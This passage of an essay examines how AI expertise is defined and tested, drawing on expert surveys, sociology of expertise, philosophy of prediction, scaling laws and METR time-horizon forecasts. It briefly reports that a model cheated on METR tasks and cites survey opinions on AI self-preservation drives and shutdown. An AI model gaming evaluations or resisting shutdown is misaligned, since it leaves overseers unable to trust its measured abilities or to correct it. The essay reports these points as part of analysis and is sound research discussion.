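Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of an expert, but people who organise expert surveys still have to write entry criteria. In doing so, they adopt a view of what an expert is, usually without defending it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study defines experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" concerning harms from AI. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory, think tank or government AI agency, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance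 and risk. Preprints counted if they had circulated widely and others had taken them up.

Of the 272 participants, 269 met the first criterion, professional experience, and 231 met the second, research contributions. Since 228 met both, only three qualified through research alone, while 41 qualified through experience alone. The screening did not test knowledge separately. In effect, an expert was someone a relevant organisation had employed for two years, which is closer to a reputational account than the study's definition suggests.

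LEAP's organisers are more open about wanting prominent experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they looked for those whom policymakers, business leaders and others would be most inclined to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, authors of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at influential policy institutes. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 took part. Invited experts could recommend others, who had to fit one of these categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for PhD students and postgraduate researchers).

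| | Delphi study | LEAP, first three surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 272 | 339 |
| Main route to entry | Two years in a relevant role | Citations, conference papers or employer |
| Could people nominate themselves? | Yes | No, but invited experts could recommend others |
| Largest group | University staff (102 of the 227 who gave their type of employer) | AI policy experts (119) |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 9 | 20 at the five companies LEAP names |
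| Was a record of accurate forecasts required? | No | No |

A citation can be evidence of the contribution to research that RO-CAP requires, but it also shows that other researchers have noticed the work. Money raised by a company shows only that investors believe in the company. LEAP applies a standard of accuracy to its 60 superforecasters, but it uses the word "expert" only for the people it chose mainly for their standing.

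The leader and the researcher could probably join both LEAP and the Delphi study. The writer could join LEAP by appearing on *TIME*'s list, but would need a relevant job or three research contributions to join the Delphi study. Shyler's equivalent in AI, who makes discoveries and avoids people, would struggle to get into LEAP unless other researchers had cited her work.

Participants in the Delphi study also decided for themselves which of 24 kinds of risk they had expertise in, and rated the severity of only those. The totals for each kind add up to 2,296, so the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight. The most people (163) claimed expertise in the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, and the fewest (34) in environmental harm. Some of these kinds of risk overlap, but it would be surprising if so many people were experts, by any of the accounts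 here, on subjects as different as fraud, weapons and unemployment.

These participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They also say that they did not choose participants for their forecasting record. They wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, which is a good reason to choose specialists but does not show that the specialists' probabilities are accurate.

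There is some evidence that selection matters less than one might fear. In LEAP, 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. When the organisers gave these respondents less weight to correct for this, the overall results barely changed. Differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts were also small and rarely statistically significant. However, LEAP chose all four groups largely for their prominence, so their agreement can't show what equally capable but little-known people would have said.

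Choosing experts by reputation is hardest when very few researchers specialise in the subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey on one such subject, when computers might have conscious experiences. Of the 67 participants, 18 were digital minds researchers and the rest came from AI research and policy, forecasting, philosophy and other fields. The organisers warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already considered digital minds plausible or important. People who think the subject is nonsense rarely spend years working on it, so few of them have the publications or the job that would get them onto such a panel.

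## Those who do the work and those who can only discuss it

LEAP and the Delphi study chose their experts mostly by job and publications. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans instead classify people by how much contact they have had with those who do a field's work. They call this classification a periodic table of expertises. It suits the debate about AI because many people who speak about AI's risks have never trained a model, and many model developers have not studied those risks.

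### From slogans to research

The main part of the table has five levels:

1. *Beer-mat knowledge* is a fact or slogan that might win a point in a pub quiz, such as "language models predict the next word".
2. *Popular understanding* comes from serious journalism and popular books.
3. *Primary source knowledge* comes from reading a field's research papers.
4. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in a field's spoken language, gained by long contact with its practitioners, without the ability to do its work.
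5. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it.

Collins (2016) explains in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that anyone with a general education and a library can reach the third level. The two levels above it also require the field's tacit knowledge, which its members pick up from each other and have not written down, often because they can't. Cardiff University's *Publications*, an annotated list of the group's work, gives an example from the 1970s. Scientists managed to build a new type of laser only if they had spent significant time with people who had already built one. One of these builders then had enormous difficulty making a second, although his first was working across the laboratory.

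Tacit knowledge also includes knowing which papers to ignore. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years earlier. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found he was the only person who had read it. They no longer trusted Weber's work, but an outsider could not have learned this from the paper, which looked respectable.

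An outsider who doesn't know which papers specialists ignore can do great harm. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read some papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred the public health service from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. All but a few mavericks in the field accepted that AZT worked. The sociologist Martin Weinel classifies Mbeki's understanding of AZT as primary source knowledge.

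This kind of tacit knowledge is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who share it. Someone who joined a machine learning laboratory in 2012 would probably have learned from colleagues to ignore papers about AI catastrophe, while someone who joined a safety group would have learned to take them seriously.

### Later changes to the scheme

Collins and Evans revised the upper levels in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), where they say that all contributory experts are also interactional experts. A physicist on a large project practises only one or two specialties and understands the others by talking to colleagues. Collins and Evans now use the term "special" interactional experts for people who speak the language of a field without practising it, such as Collins himself among physicists.

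The border between the top two levels is still unclear. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they can't say which side literary critics and scientific peer reviewers belong on. They find this philosophically irritating but think it does little practical harm. It matters more for the future of AI, where much of the work consists of argument.

The same paper splits *referred expertise*, which is expertise from one field applied to another, into two kinds. *Technical referred expertise* transfers technical knowledge, so it requires interactional expertise in the new field. For example, an engineer who has estimated the chance of accidents at nuclear plants might adapt those methods to AI, but only after learning how AI systems fail. *Referred discrimination* transfers experience of judging people. The same engineer might know that people who champion a design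 tend to exaggerate how ready it is, and could use that to judge an AI company's claims without understanding its models.

Referred discrimination is a form of *meta-expertise*, the ability to judge the expertise of others. Some meta-expertise requires no technical knowledge. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in England doubted its official reassurances because they knew it had not been fully open in the past. Likewise, a clerk at an AI company who finds that managers have hidden a test result could give outsiders a good reason to distrust the company's claims.

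### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, adapted from the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions a real member and someone pretending to be one, without seeing either, and tries to tell them apart.

In experiments published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch pretended to have it. Judges could not distinguish the colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, but they could tell who lacked perfect pitch. Collins and Evans argue that this is because colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while few people spend much time with anyone who has perfect pitch.

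Collins then took the test himself, after about ten years of intense contact with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. One of them wrote seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine others saw both sets of answers and knew that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a larger test in 2015, when Collins had less contact with the field. Nine people answered eight new questions, such as why a future detector should be underground. Markers scored each answer from 1 (does not know the physics) to 4 (knows it), so totals could range from 8 to 32.

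| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

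Collins scored far closer to the specialists than the astronomers and astrophysicists did, even though they worked in the same department as the specialists. The markers in the last column could hardly tell anyone apart. If legislators are in a similar position with AI, a fluent answer from someone who has read a few articles may impress them as much as a specialist's.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The first test compared Collins with only one physicist, whose answers may have been unusually poor. Its rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove clues from style. In a later study, blind people passed as sighted more successfully than sighted people passed as blind. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out that some participants in that study played more than one role, but the analysis treated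 all the results as independent. In their own version, they asked people to describe how they would cross a street, and they also found evidence that people acquire this expertise through immersion.

A more basic limit is that the game only measures whether someone answers as members of a group would. In physics this is a good sign of understanding, because the group has checked many of its answers. Someone who passed as an AI safety researcher would show that they understand what safety researchers think, but not that those researchers are right.

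Collins wrote in 2016 that fluent speech was still a distant dream for computers, because he thought fluency came from living in a society. Language models now discuss technical subjects fluently after learning mostly from text. If a model passed the gravitational-wave test, Collins would have to accept either that this expertise doesn't require joining a community or that the test doesn't detect what people gain by joining one.

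### Six people in the AI debate

The table shows where six hypothetical people fall in the scheme. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

| Person | Contributory expertise | Interactional expertise, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains frontier models | Building models | Safety research |
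| Alignment researcher | Safety research | Training the largest models |
| Philosopher who works beside engineers | Philosophy | Building models and safety research |
| Journalist who has covered AI for years | Journalism | Whatever their regular sources work on |
| Superforecaster | Forecasting over months | Often none, only primary source knowledge |
| Celebrated scientist who now warns of catastrophe | The research of their active years | The field as it is today |

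The philosopher could contribute to the engineers' work as well as discuss it. Suppose the engineers design a test for lying, and the philosopher notices that it would also flag a model that had merely made a mistake. This skill, brought from another field, is technical referred expertise, and the philosopher needs to understand the test to use it. A journalist who interviews researchers every week may understand the test equally well but have no similar skill to apply.

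The celebrated scientist's position depends on how recently they worked in the field. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure that the physicists had answered a question about underground detectors wrongly. He thought detectors were put underground mainly to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins also knew fewer of the people in the field. He saved emails from 45 people in the first two days after a possible detection in September 2015, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years before.

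AI has changed much more than gravitational-wave physics in the past ten years. A scientist who stopped doing research in 2019 has never trained a system that can do a week's work by itself, and may not know which of today's results specialists distrust. Collins and Evans mention Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two eminent scientists whose outdated expertise contributed to Mbeki's decision about AZT. But some arguments about AI risk don't depend on the details of current systems, and a scientist who has left research may understand those as well as anyone. The audience needs to know whether an argument depends on those details.

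### Whether long-range forecasting is a practice

Contributory expertise requires a practice to contribute to. Building models is clearly a practice, since engineers can see whether their methods produce a better model. Safety research is another, in which people design experiments, publish them and find mistakes in each other's work. It is less clear whether forecasting AI's course over decades is a third.

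By the standards of Collins and Evans, long-range AI forecasters probably have their own specialist language. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) say that a group has such a language if an outsider would find it hard to pass as a member in an imitation game. Parents are such a group, but people who wear shoelaces are not. Long-range AI forecasters have their own vocabulary, standard methods such as extrapolating the growth of computing power, and opinions about whose forecasts deserve attention, so a newcomer would need some time to pass as one of them.

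But this standard does not require accuracy. Collins writes that a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy, but Goldman would reject this because he defines experts by their true beliefs. Without a requirement of accuracy, a forecaster can contribute to the practice, for instance by finding an error in a widely used model of chip production, even if everyone's dates for AGI are wrong by decades.

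Economic forecasters don't rely only on their models, according to Evans's study of them. They adjust their predictions after talking to academics, officials and business people, and some run private clubs whose paying members also give them information. People who forecast AI can learn from company insiders in much the same way. But economists soon find out what happened to inflation or unemployment, so they can discover that a well-connected colleague is usually wrong. AI forecasters don't get such quick results, so talking to insiders may make their forecasts more alike without making them more accurate.

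### How many AI experts know the safety literature

Many contributory experts on building AI know little about the arguments that it could be catastrophic. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that funded the survey.

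| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival | 63% | 21% |
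| Coherent extrapolated volition: what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Field describes two clusters of views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held one belief in a cluster tended to hold the others.

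The experts don't divide neatly into two camps. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone could reasonably think that the risk is 2 percent, that activists exaggerate it, and that 2 percent is still alarming.

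The safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than everyone else with the claim that people can always turn AI off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average was 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry. But every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

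Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Some results fit this. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Other links were weak. Knowing instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion (0.23²).

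Scepticism may also explain why some people know little about the arguments, since those who find the first one they hear unconvincing have little reason to read more. Field had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from four, and then asked for their opinions again. The passages included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage should have changed opinions more, although a few pages can't replace years of reading.

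People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most barely knew the term. 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Many of them have probably done this for years without using the name.

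How much it matters that someone doesn't know a literature depends partly on whether the literature is any good, which the two sides dispute. An astronomer who can't explain what an astrologer means by a "house" is no worse at predicting the future for it, and a sceptic about AI risk could say the same about coherent extrapolated volition. But astronomers have independent evidence that astrology fails. Sceptics about AI risk have no comparable record of failed predictions about very capable systems, so they need to answer the arguments, which requires knowing them.

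A sceptic's unfamiliarity with the safety literature makes their opinion weaker evidence against it, but doesn't show that they are wrong. A hundred engineers who have considered an argument and rejected it are much better evidence against it than a hundred who have never heard it. An imitation game would measure understanding better than a list of terms. Sceptics could try to answer questions as safety researchers would, and safety researchers as sceptical engineers would, so that judges could see which side understood the other.

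### Why the people closest to the evidence may be less certain

People who understand a field better are not always more confident about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this when he studied nuclear missile guidance for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy knew its weaknesses. Those who supported the missile programmes and relied on this knowledge but did not produce it were more certain. People who were hostile to the programmes or favoured other weapons were the least certain. MacKenzie called this the *certainty trough*, because uncertainty is lowest in the middle group.

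The pattern would explain why a company's investors might be surer of its safety tests than the researchers who ran them. METR's study of Anthropic fits it too, since even the people who had seen the redacted evidence were significantly uncertain about what it meant. But people in AI can know some things firsthand and not others. Alignment researchers know the weaknesses of their own experiments but may take forecasts of computing power on trust, while engineers may do the reverse. Each group could be overconfident about what it takes on trust.

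MacKenzie sketched the trough from interviews about only one technology, so it gives us reason to ask where someone's confidence comes from, but it isn't a rule for finding experts. Being uncertain about a risk also doesn't mean thinking the risk is low. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or 21 percent should act as if it were 11 percent.

### Objections to the scheme

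A 2008 review of *Rethinking Expertise* in *American Scientist* argues that the book's scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but less well when several compete. The reviewer's example is a series of lawsuits over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and combined analyses of earlier studies. Knowing who was a contributory expert in each field did not help them decide which fields to rely on.

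Collins and colleagues later addressed this choice, which they call *technical formulation*. After the Chernobyl accident, British officials treated the contamination of sheep in Cumbria as a problem about radioactive isotopes, soil and plants. They left out the farmers, who knew how sheep graze on those hills. Collins and colleagues would give such choices to contributory experts from the relevant domain and social scientists who study expertise. This is sensible when people broadly agree on the domain and have overlooked part of it. It helps less with AI catastrophe, because engineers, safety researchers and economists disagree about whose domain it is, and each group would choose a different panel.

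Physics World's *Spot the physicist* (2008), another review, objects that a physicist from a different field would be a better referee for a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. The physicist has done physics and can check calculations and data. Collins easily outscored three scientists from neighbouring fields in the 2015 test, which seems to count against this objection. But answering questions about a field is different from finding mistakes in a paper, and most of the questions required explanations, at which Collins excelled.

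In a small addition to that test, Collins asked two physicists from a university that did little work on gravitational waves to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, a much larger gap than any other marker found. The other gave everyone between 17 and 19. Collins suspects that the first marker may have noticed differences in style. Two markers are too few to show whether the reviewer is right, but the reviewer's point is plausible for AI. A statistician who has never worked on language models might find a flaw in a safety experiment that a well-informed journalist would miss, while the journalist might know better which experiments researchers in the field care about.

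A third objection is that the scheme excludes citizens. The philosopher Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy want a broader definition of interactional expertise, which would cover anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with contributory experts. They think this would improve research and make technical decisions more democratic.

Collins and Evans reply with the case of parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents had strong views, a large stake and direct experience of their children's symptoms, but they could not tell from any of this whether the vaccine was the cause. A definition that made them experts on vaccine safety would be too loose. Collins and Evans separate the technical part of a decision, where only relevant expertise should count, from the political part, where every citizen has a say. In a democracy, the political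 part takes priority.

This reply is convincing about vaccines, and it excludes fewer people than it seems to. The Cumbrian farmers belonged in the technical discussion because they were contributory experts on sheep. Nurses likewise know how a hospital ward uses new software, which bears directly on how fast AI will change medicine. Collins and colleagues would usually have researchers learn to understand such people's work, which they call *virtual diversity*, rather than bring every group into the research community. Supporters of an extended peer community, which includes affected people among the reviewers, would give the nurses a direct role. Without that role, researchers would judge for themselves whether they had understood the nurses, and the nurses might be the only ones able to correct them.

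## Whether understanding how AI works allows one to predict its course

Journalists and legislators often ask people who build AI systems what those systems will be able to do in ten years, assuming that someone who understands how a thing works can also predict how it will develop. Philosophers of science have debated a general form of this assumption since the 1940s.

### The symmetry of explanation and prediction

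In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. To explain an event, a scientist deduces it from general laws and from the conditions that held beforehand. For example, a plumber can explain why a full pipe burst last night by saying that water expands when it freezes and that the temperature fell to −10 °C. Before the frost, the plumber could have used the same premises to predict the burst. Rescher explains in his history, *H2O*, that the only difference on this view is whether someone produces the argument before or after the event.

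Understanding how something works doesn't always allow one to predict its course. Evolutionary biologists can explain why finches on different islands have different beaks, but nobody could have predicted those beaks a million years earlier. Seismologists know why California has earthquakes but can't say when the next large one will come. Babylonian astronomers, by contrast, predicted eclipses of the moon without a theory of what causes them, because they had noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years.

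The philosopher Michael Scriven made the objection in 1959, with examples from evolution and medicine. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A doctor can therefore explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis, but years earlier should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

Hempel replied that such explanations are incomplete. A complete one would include whatever distinguishes the patients who get paresis from those who don't, and would have allowed a prediction. He was less sure that every good prediction could serve as an explanation, since spots inside a child's mouth predict the other symptoms of measles without explaining them. His reply may support the half of the thesis that says every good explanation could have served as a prediction, but it doesn't help forecasters much,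 because hardly any explanation of AI progress is complete in this sense.

The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks her colleagues went too far in separating explanation from prediction. In 2009 she argued that explanations are valuable largely because they help people think of new predictions, and that testing these predictions stops people from accepting an explanation merely because it fits what they already know. A biologist should be able to predict that bacteria exposed to an antibiotic will evolve resistance, but doesn't have to predict the next species of finch. Similarly, someone who claims to understand AI progress should be able to name some result that they expect and other people don't.

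### Predictive experts in the inexact sciences

Olaf Helmer worked with Hempel and Oppenheim in the 1940s. He then joined RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, where planners needed forecasts that they could not derive from any known scientific law. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1960), Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg, and Rescher accepted that explanation and prediction have the same structure in exact sciences, but denied this for inexact ones. They counted engineering, medicine and most social sciences as inexact.

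A good explanation should leave little doubt about why something happened, but a prediction can be useful if it is better than the alternatives. According to *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* (Aligica and Herritt, 2009), Helmer held that forecasters need not derive their predictions strictly from laws, and that tacit and local knowledge is crucial to them. For example, a diplomat who has spent twenty years in a country may rightly expect its government to fall without being able to state all the reasons.

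If experts don't have to give a full argument, we need some other way to tell who they are. Helmer and Rescher judge predictive experts by how reliable they are compared with an ordinary person, because anyone who lives in a desert can be right nearly all the time by forecasting dry weather every day. Like Goldman's definition, theirs depends on the choice of comparison group, a problem that Bolger also raises in a paper for designers of computer systems. For example, the participants in the XPT beat the public but not a simple trend formula.

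Statistical formulas usually predict at least as reliably as experts who have the same information. The psychologist Paul Meehl reported this result from 20 studies in 1954, and almost every clear comparison since then has had the same result. One formula accounts for 83 percent of the variation in auction prices of mature red Bordeaux without requiring anyone to taste the wine.

Helmer's method for using expert judgment was Delphi, which relies on repeated anonymous questionnaires and which Saeri and colleagues used for their survey of AI risks. RAND first tried it in the early 1950s, to estimate how many bombs a military campaign would require. Rescher says that the answers should converge over several rounds, and that organisers can increase the pressure to converge by discarding extreme answers. Convergence produced this way is poor evidence of accuracy. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974),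 Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically.

### When a mechanism supports a forecast

Helmer and Rescher show that a forecaster can do without an explanation if they have a good record. For AI decades from now nobody has such a record, so it is worth asking when an explanation could take its place. Knowing the mechanism behind something, meaning the causes that produce it and how they interact, supports a forecast under three conditions:

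- The mechanism largely determines the outcome.
- The forecaster can measure or predict what goes into it.
- It will keep working in the same way until the date of the forecast.

Modern astronomers meet all three conditions when they predict an eclipse. Seismologists can't measure the stress deep in a fault, so they give the chance of a large earthquake over several decades rather than a date. Economists have trouble with the last condition, because people change their behaviour when governments act on what economists have learned about it.

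Someone who forecasts from a pattern will be right as long as the pattern continues, but can't tell when it will stop. Eclipses linked by the Babylonian cycle shift slightly each time, and each series ends after twelve to fifteen centuries. An astronomer who knows the orbits can calculate when a series will end, while someone who knows only the cycle would be surprised. People often consult an expert on AI because they want to know whether a trend will continue.

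### Scaling laws

The best forecasts that engineers make about AI models come from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the size of its training run. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a very large amount of text. A simple scaling law has the form

loss = E + A × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the computing power used in training, and engineers estimate the constants E, A and b from small runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the part of the loss above E by about 11 percent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

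Forecasts of loss come close to meeting the three conditions. If engineers keep the rest of their method the same, computing power largely determines the loss. The company decides how much computing power to use, and the relation has held over a huge range of sizes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasts that carry a real predictive signal, but it calls the laws an empirical regularity. Researchers don't agree on why the laws hold, so in that respect the laws are more like the Babylonian cycle than the theory of gravity.

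Legislators want to know about abilities, which are much harder to predict than loss. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get every step right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will finish the task 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 98 percent per step, it will finish 36 percent of the time, and at 99.5 percent, it will finish 78 percent. Small, steady gains on each step can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

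An engineer who knew exactly how success at each step relates to success at a whole task could use a model's reliability at each step to predict whether it will complete the task. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an engineer can't tell from it how reliable a model will be at each step of, say, an audit. Companies also train models further after the stage that the scaling law describes. An engineer could therefore predict the loss of next year's model almost perfectly and still know little more than an accountant about whether it will be able to do the audit.

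### METR's time horizons

METR forecasts abilities more directly, relying very little on an understanding of how models work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success, and its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

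METR fits an exponential trend to these horizons because it matches past data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why horizons grow.

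The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with a new set of tasks and 165 days with the old one. The models were the same, but the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for some older models and raised them for some newer ones.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panelists when the 80 percent horizon, then 1.5 hours, would reach 8 hours. The table shows their answers beside their forecasts for the end of 2026. The last two rows show what they would have predicted by extending the trend from 20 April, when the survey opened. METR says the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar, so the same doubling times should roughly apply.

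| Source of forecast | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | When it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |

METR earlier estimated the doubling time at seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The median expert's forecast for 2026 fits that older trend almost exactly, but the forecast that AI will reach eight hours in 2030 implies considerably slower growth than even the older trend.

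The early results favour the faster trend. The Mythos preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, with nearly eight months of the year left. Faisal reported that by late 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the 50 percent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually do, we can roughly estimate the 80 percent horizon. *tdko's shortform*, another forum post, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 with a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. With the same ratio, 40 hours at 50 percent would mean about 7 hours at 80 percent, twice the median expert's forecast.

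The most recent figures are also the least certain. In May METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, only 5 of which, out of 228, take a person 16 hours or longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

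Forecasters who trust the trend still have to decide which part of it to extend. Cotra calculated that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50 percent horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace, but even that soon looked much too low.

*METR Time Horizons* uses a mechanism to predict when the trend will change. It estimates that recent growth is about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes both changes to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company that uses 1 percent of its computing power for this can increase the amount tenfold without buying more chips, but a company that already uses half can't. Faisal's figure of a doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to about 10 times a year,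 so the slowdown has not appeared yet, though the prediction has another year to come true. Someone who only extended the trend would not have made this prediction, which is why it is the kind Douglas wants from an explanation.

### The record of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, relies much more on an assumed mechanism, in which AI speeds up programming, faster programming speeds up AI research, and this research produces better AI. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

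The project used to date this milestone from METR's horizons, but it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough. In 2026 it therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, then

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) ÷ (current − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that programmers at leading companies currently worked twice as fast with AI, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. These guesses imply an automated coder in 21 months. The table changes only his figure for the current speed-up.

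| Current speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 times | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

METR thought its study was biased downwards, and the staff probably overestimated their gains, so the truth may well lie between the extremes. Still, uncertainty about the present changes the answer by a factor of more than three. The full model has more parts but needs the same input. Its developers also had to correct the mechanism itself, which until recently left out the time companies need to retrain models with new methods. Including that time made a very fast takeoff less likely.

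In its latest comparison, the project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it includes. The scenario matched events well for early 2026, when AI takes over much coding work, but not for mid-2026, when China's government brings the country's AI projects together. The project's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The mechanism concerns programming and research, so it is not surprising that it was a poor guide to governments and public opinion.

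One of the scenario's curves, which assumed that each doubling of METR's time horizon would take less time than the last, was clearly too steep. According to tdko, it put the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours at the end of 2025, but the highest measured value was still below that in May 2026. LEAP's experts seem to have forecast too little progress a few months later, so neither extrapolating from an assumed mechanism nor cautious judgment has been reliably more accurate.

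The pace of 70 to 90 percent is also weak evidence about whether the mechanism is right. Most of the progress the project could measure would have happened if companies had just kept increasing spending on the same methods, and AI was only starting to speed up research noticeably. The project also graded itself, and Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks independent validation of its influential models. The project's newest dates apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the forecast if a government slows AI down.

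### Why panelists doubted that AI would solve a famous problem

Many people who expected less of AI also based their arguments on how it works. In its second survey, LEAP collected panelists' reasons for their Millennium Prize forecasts. Now that AI has solved two of the problems, we can examine those reasons.

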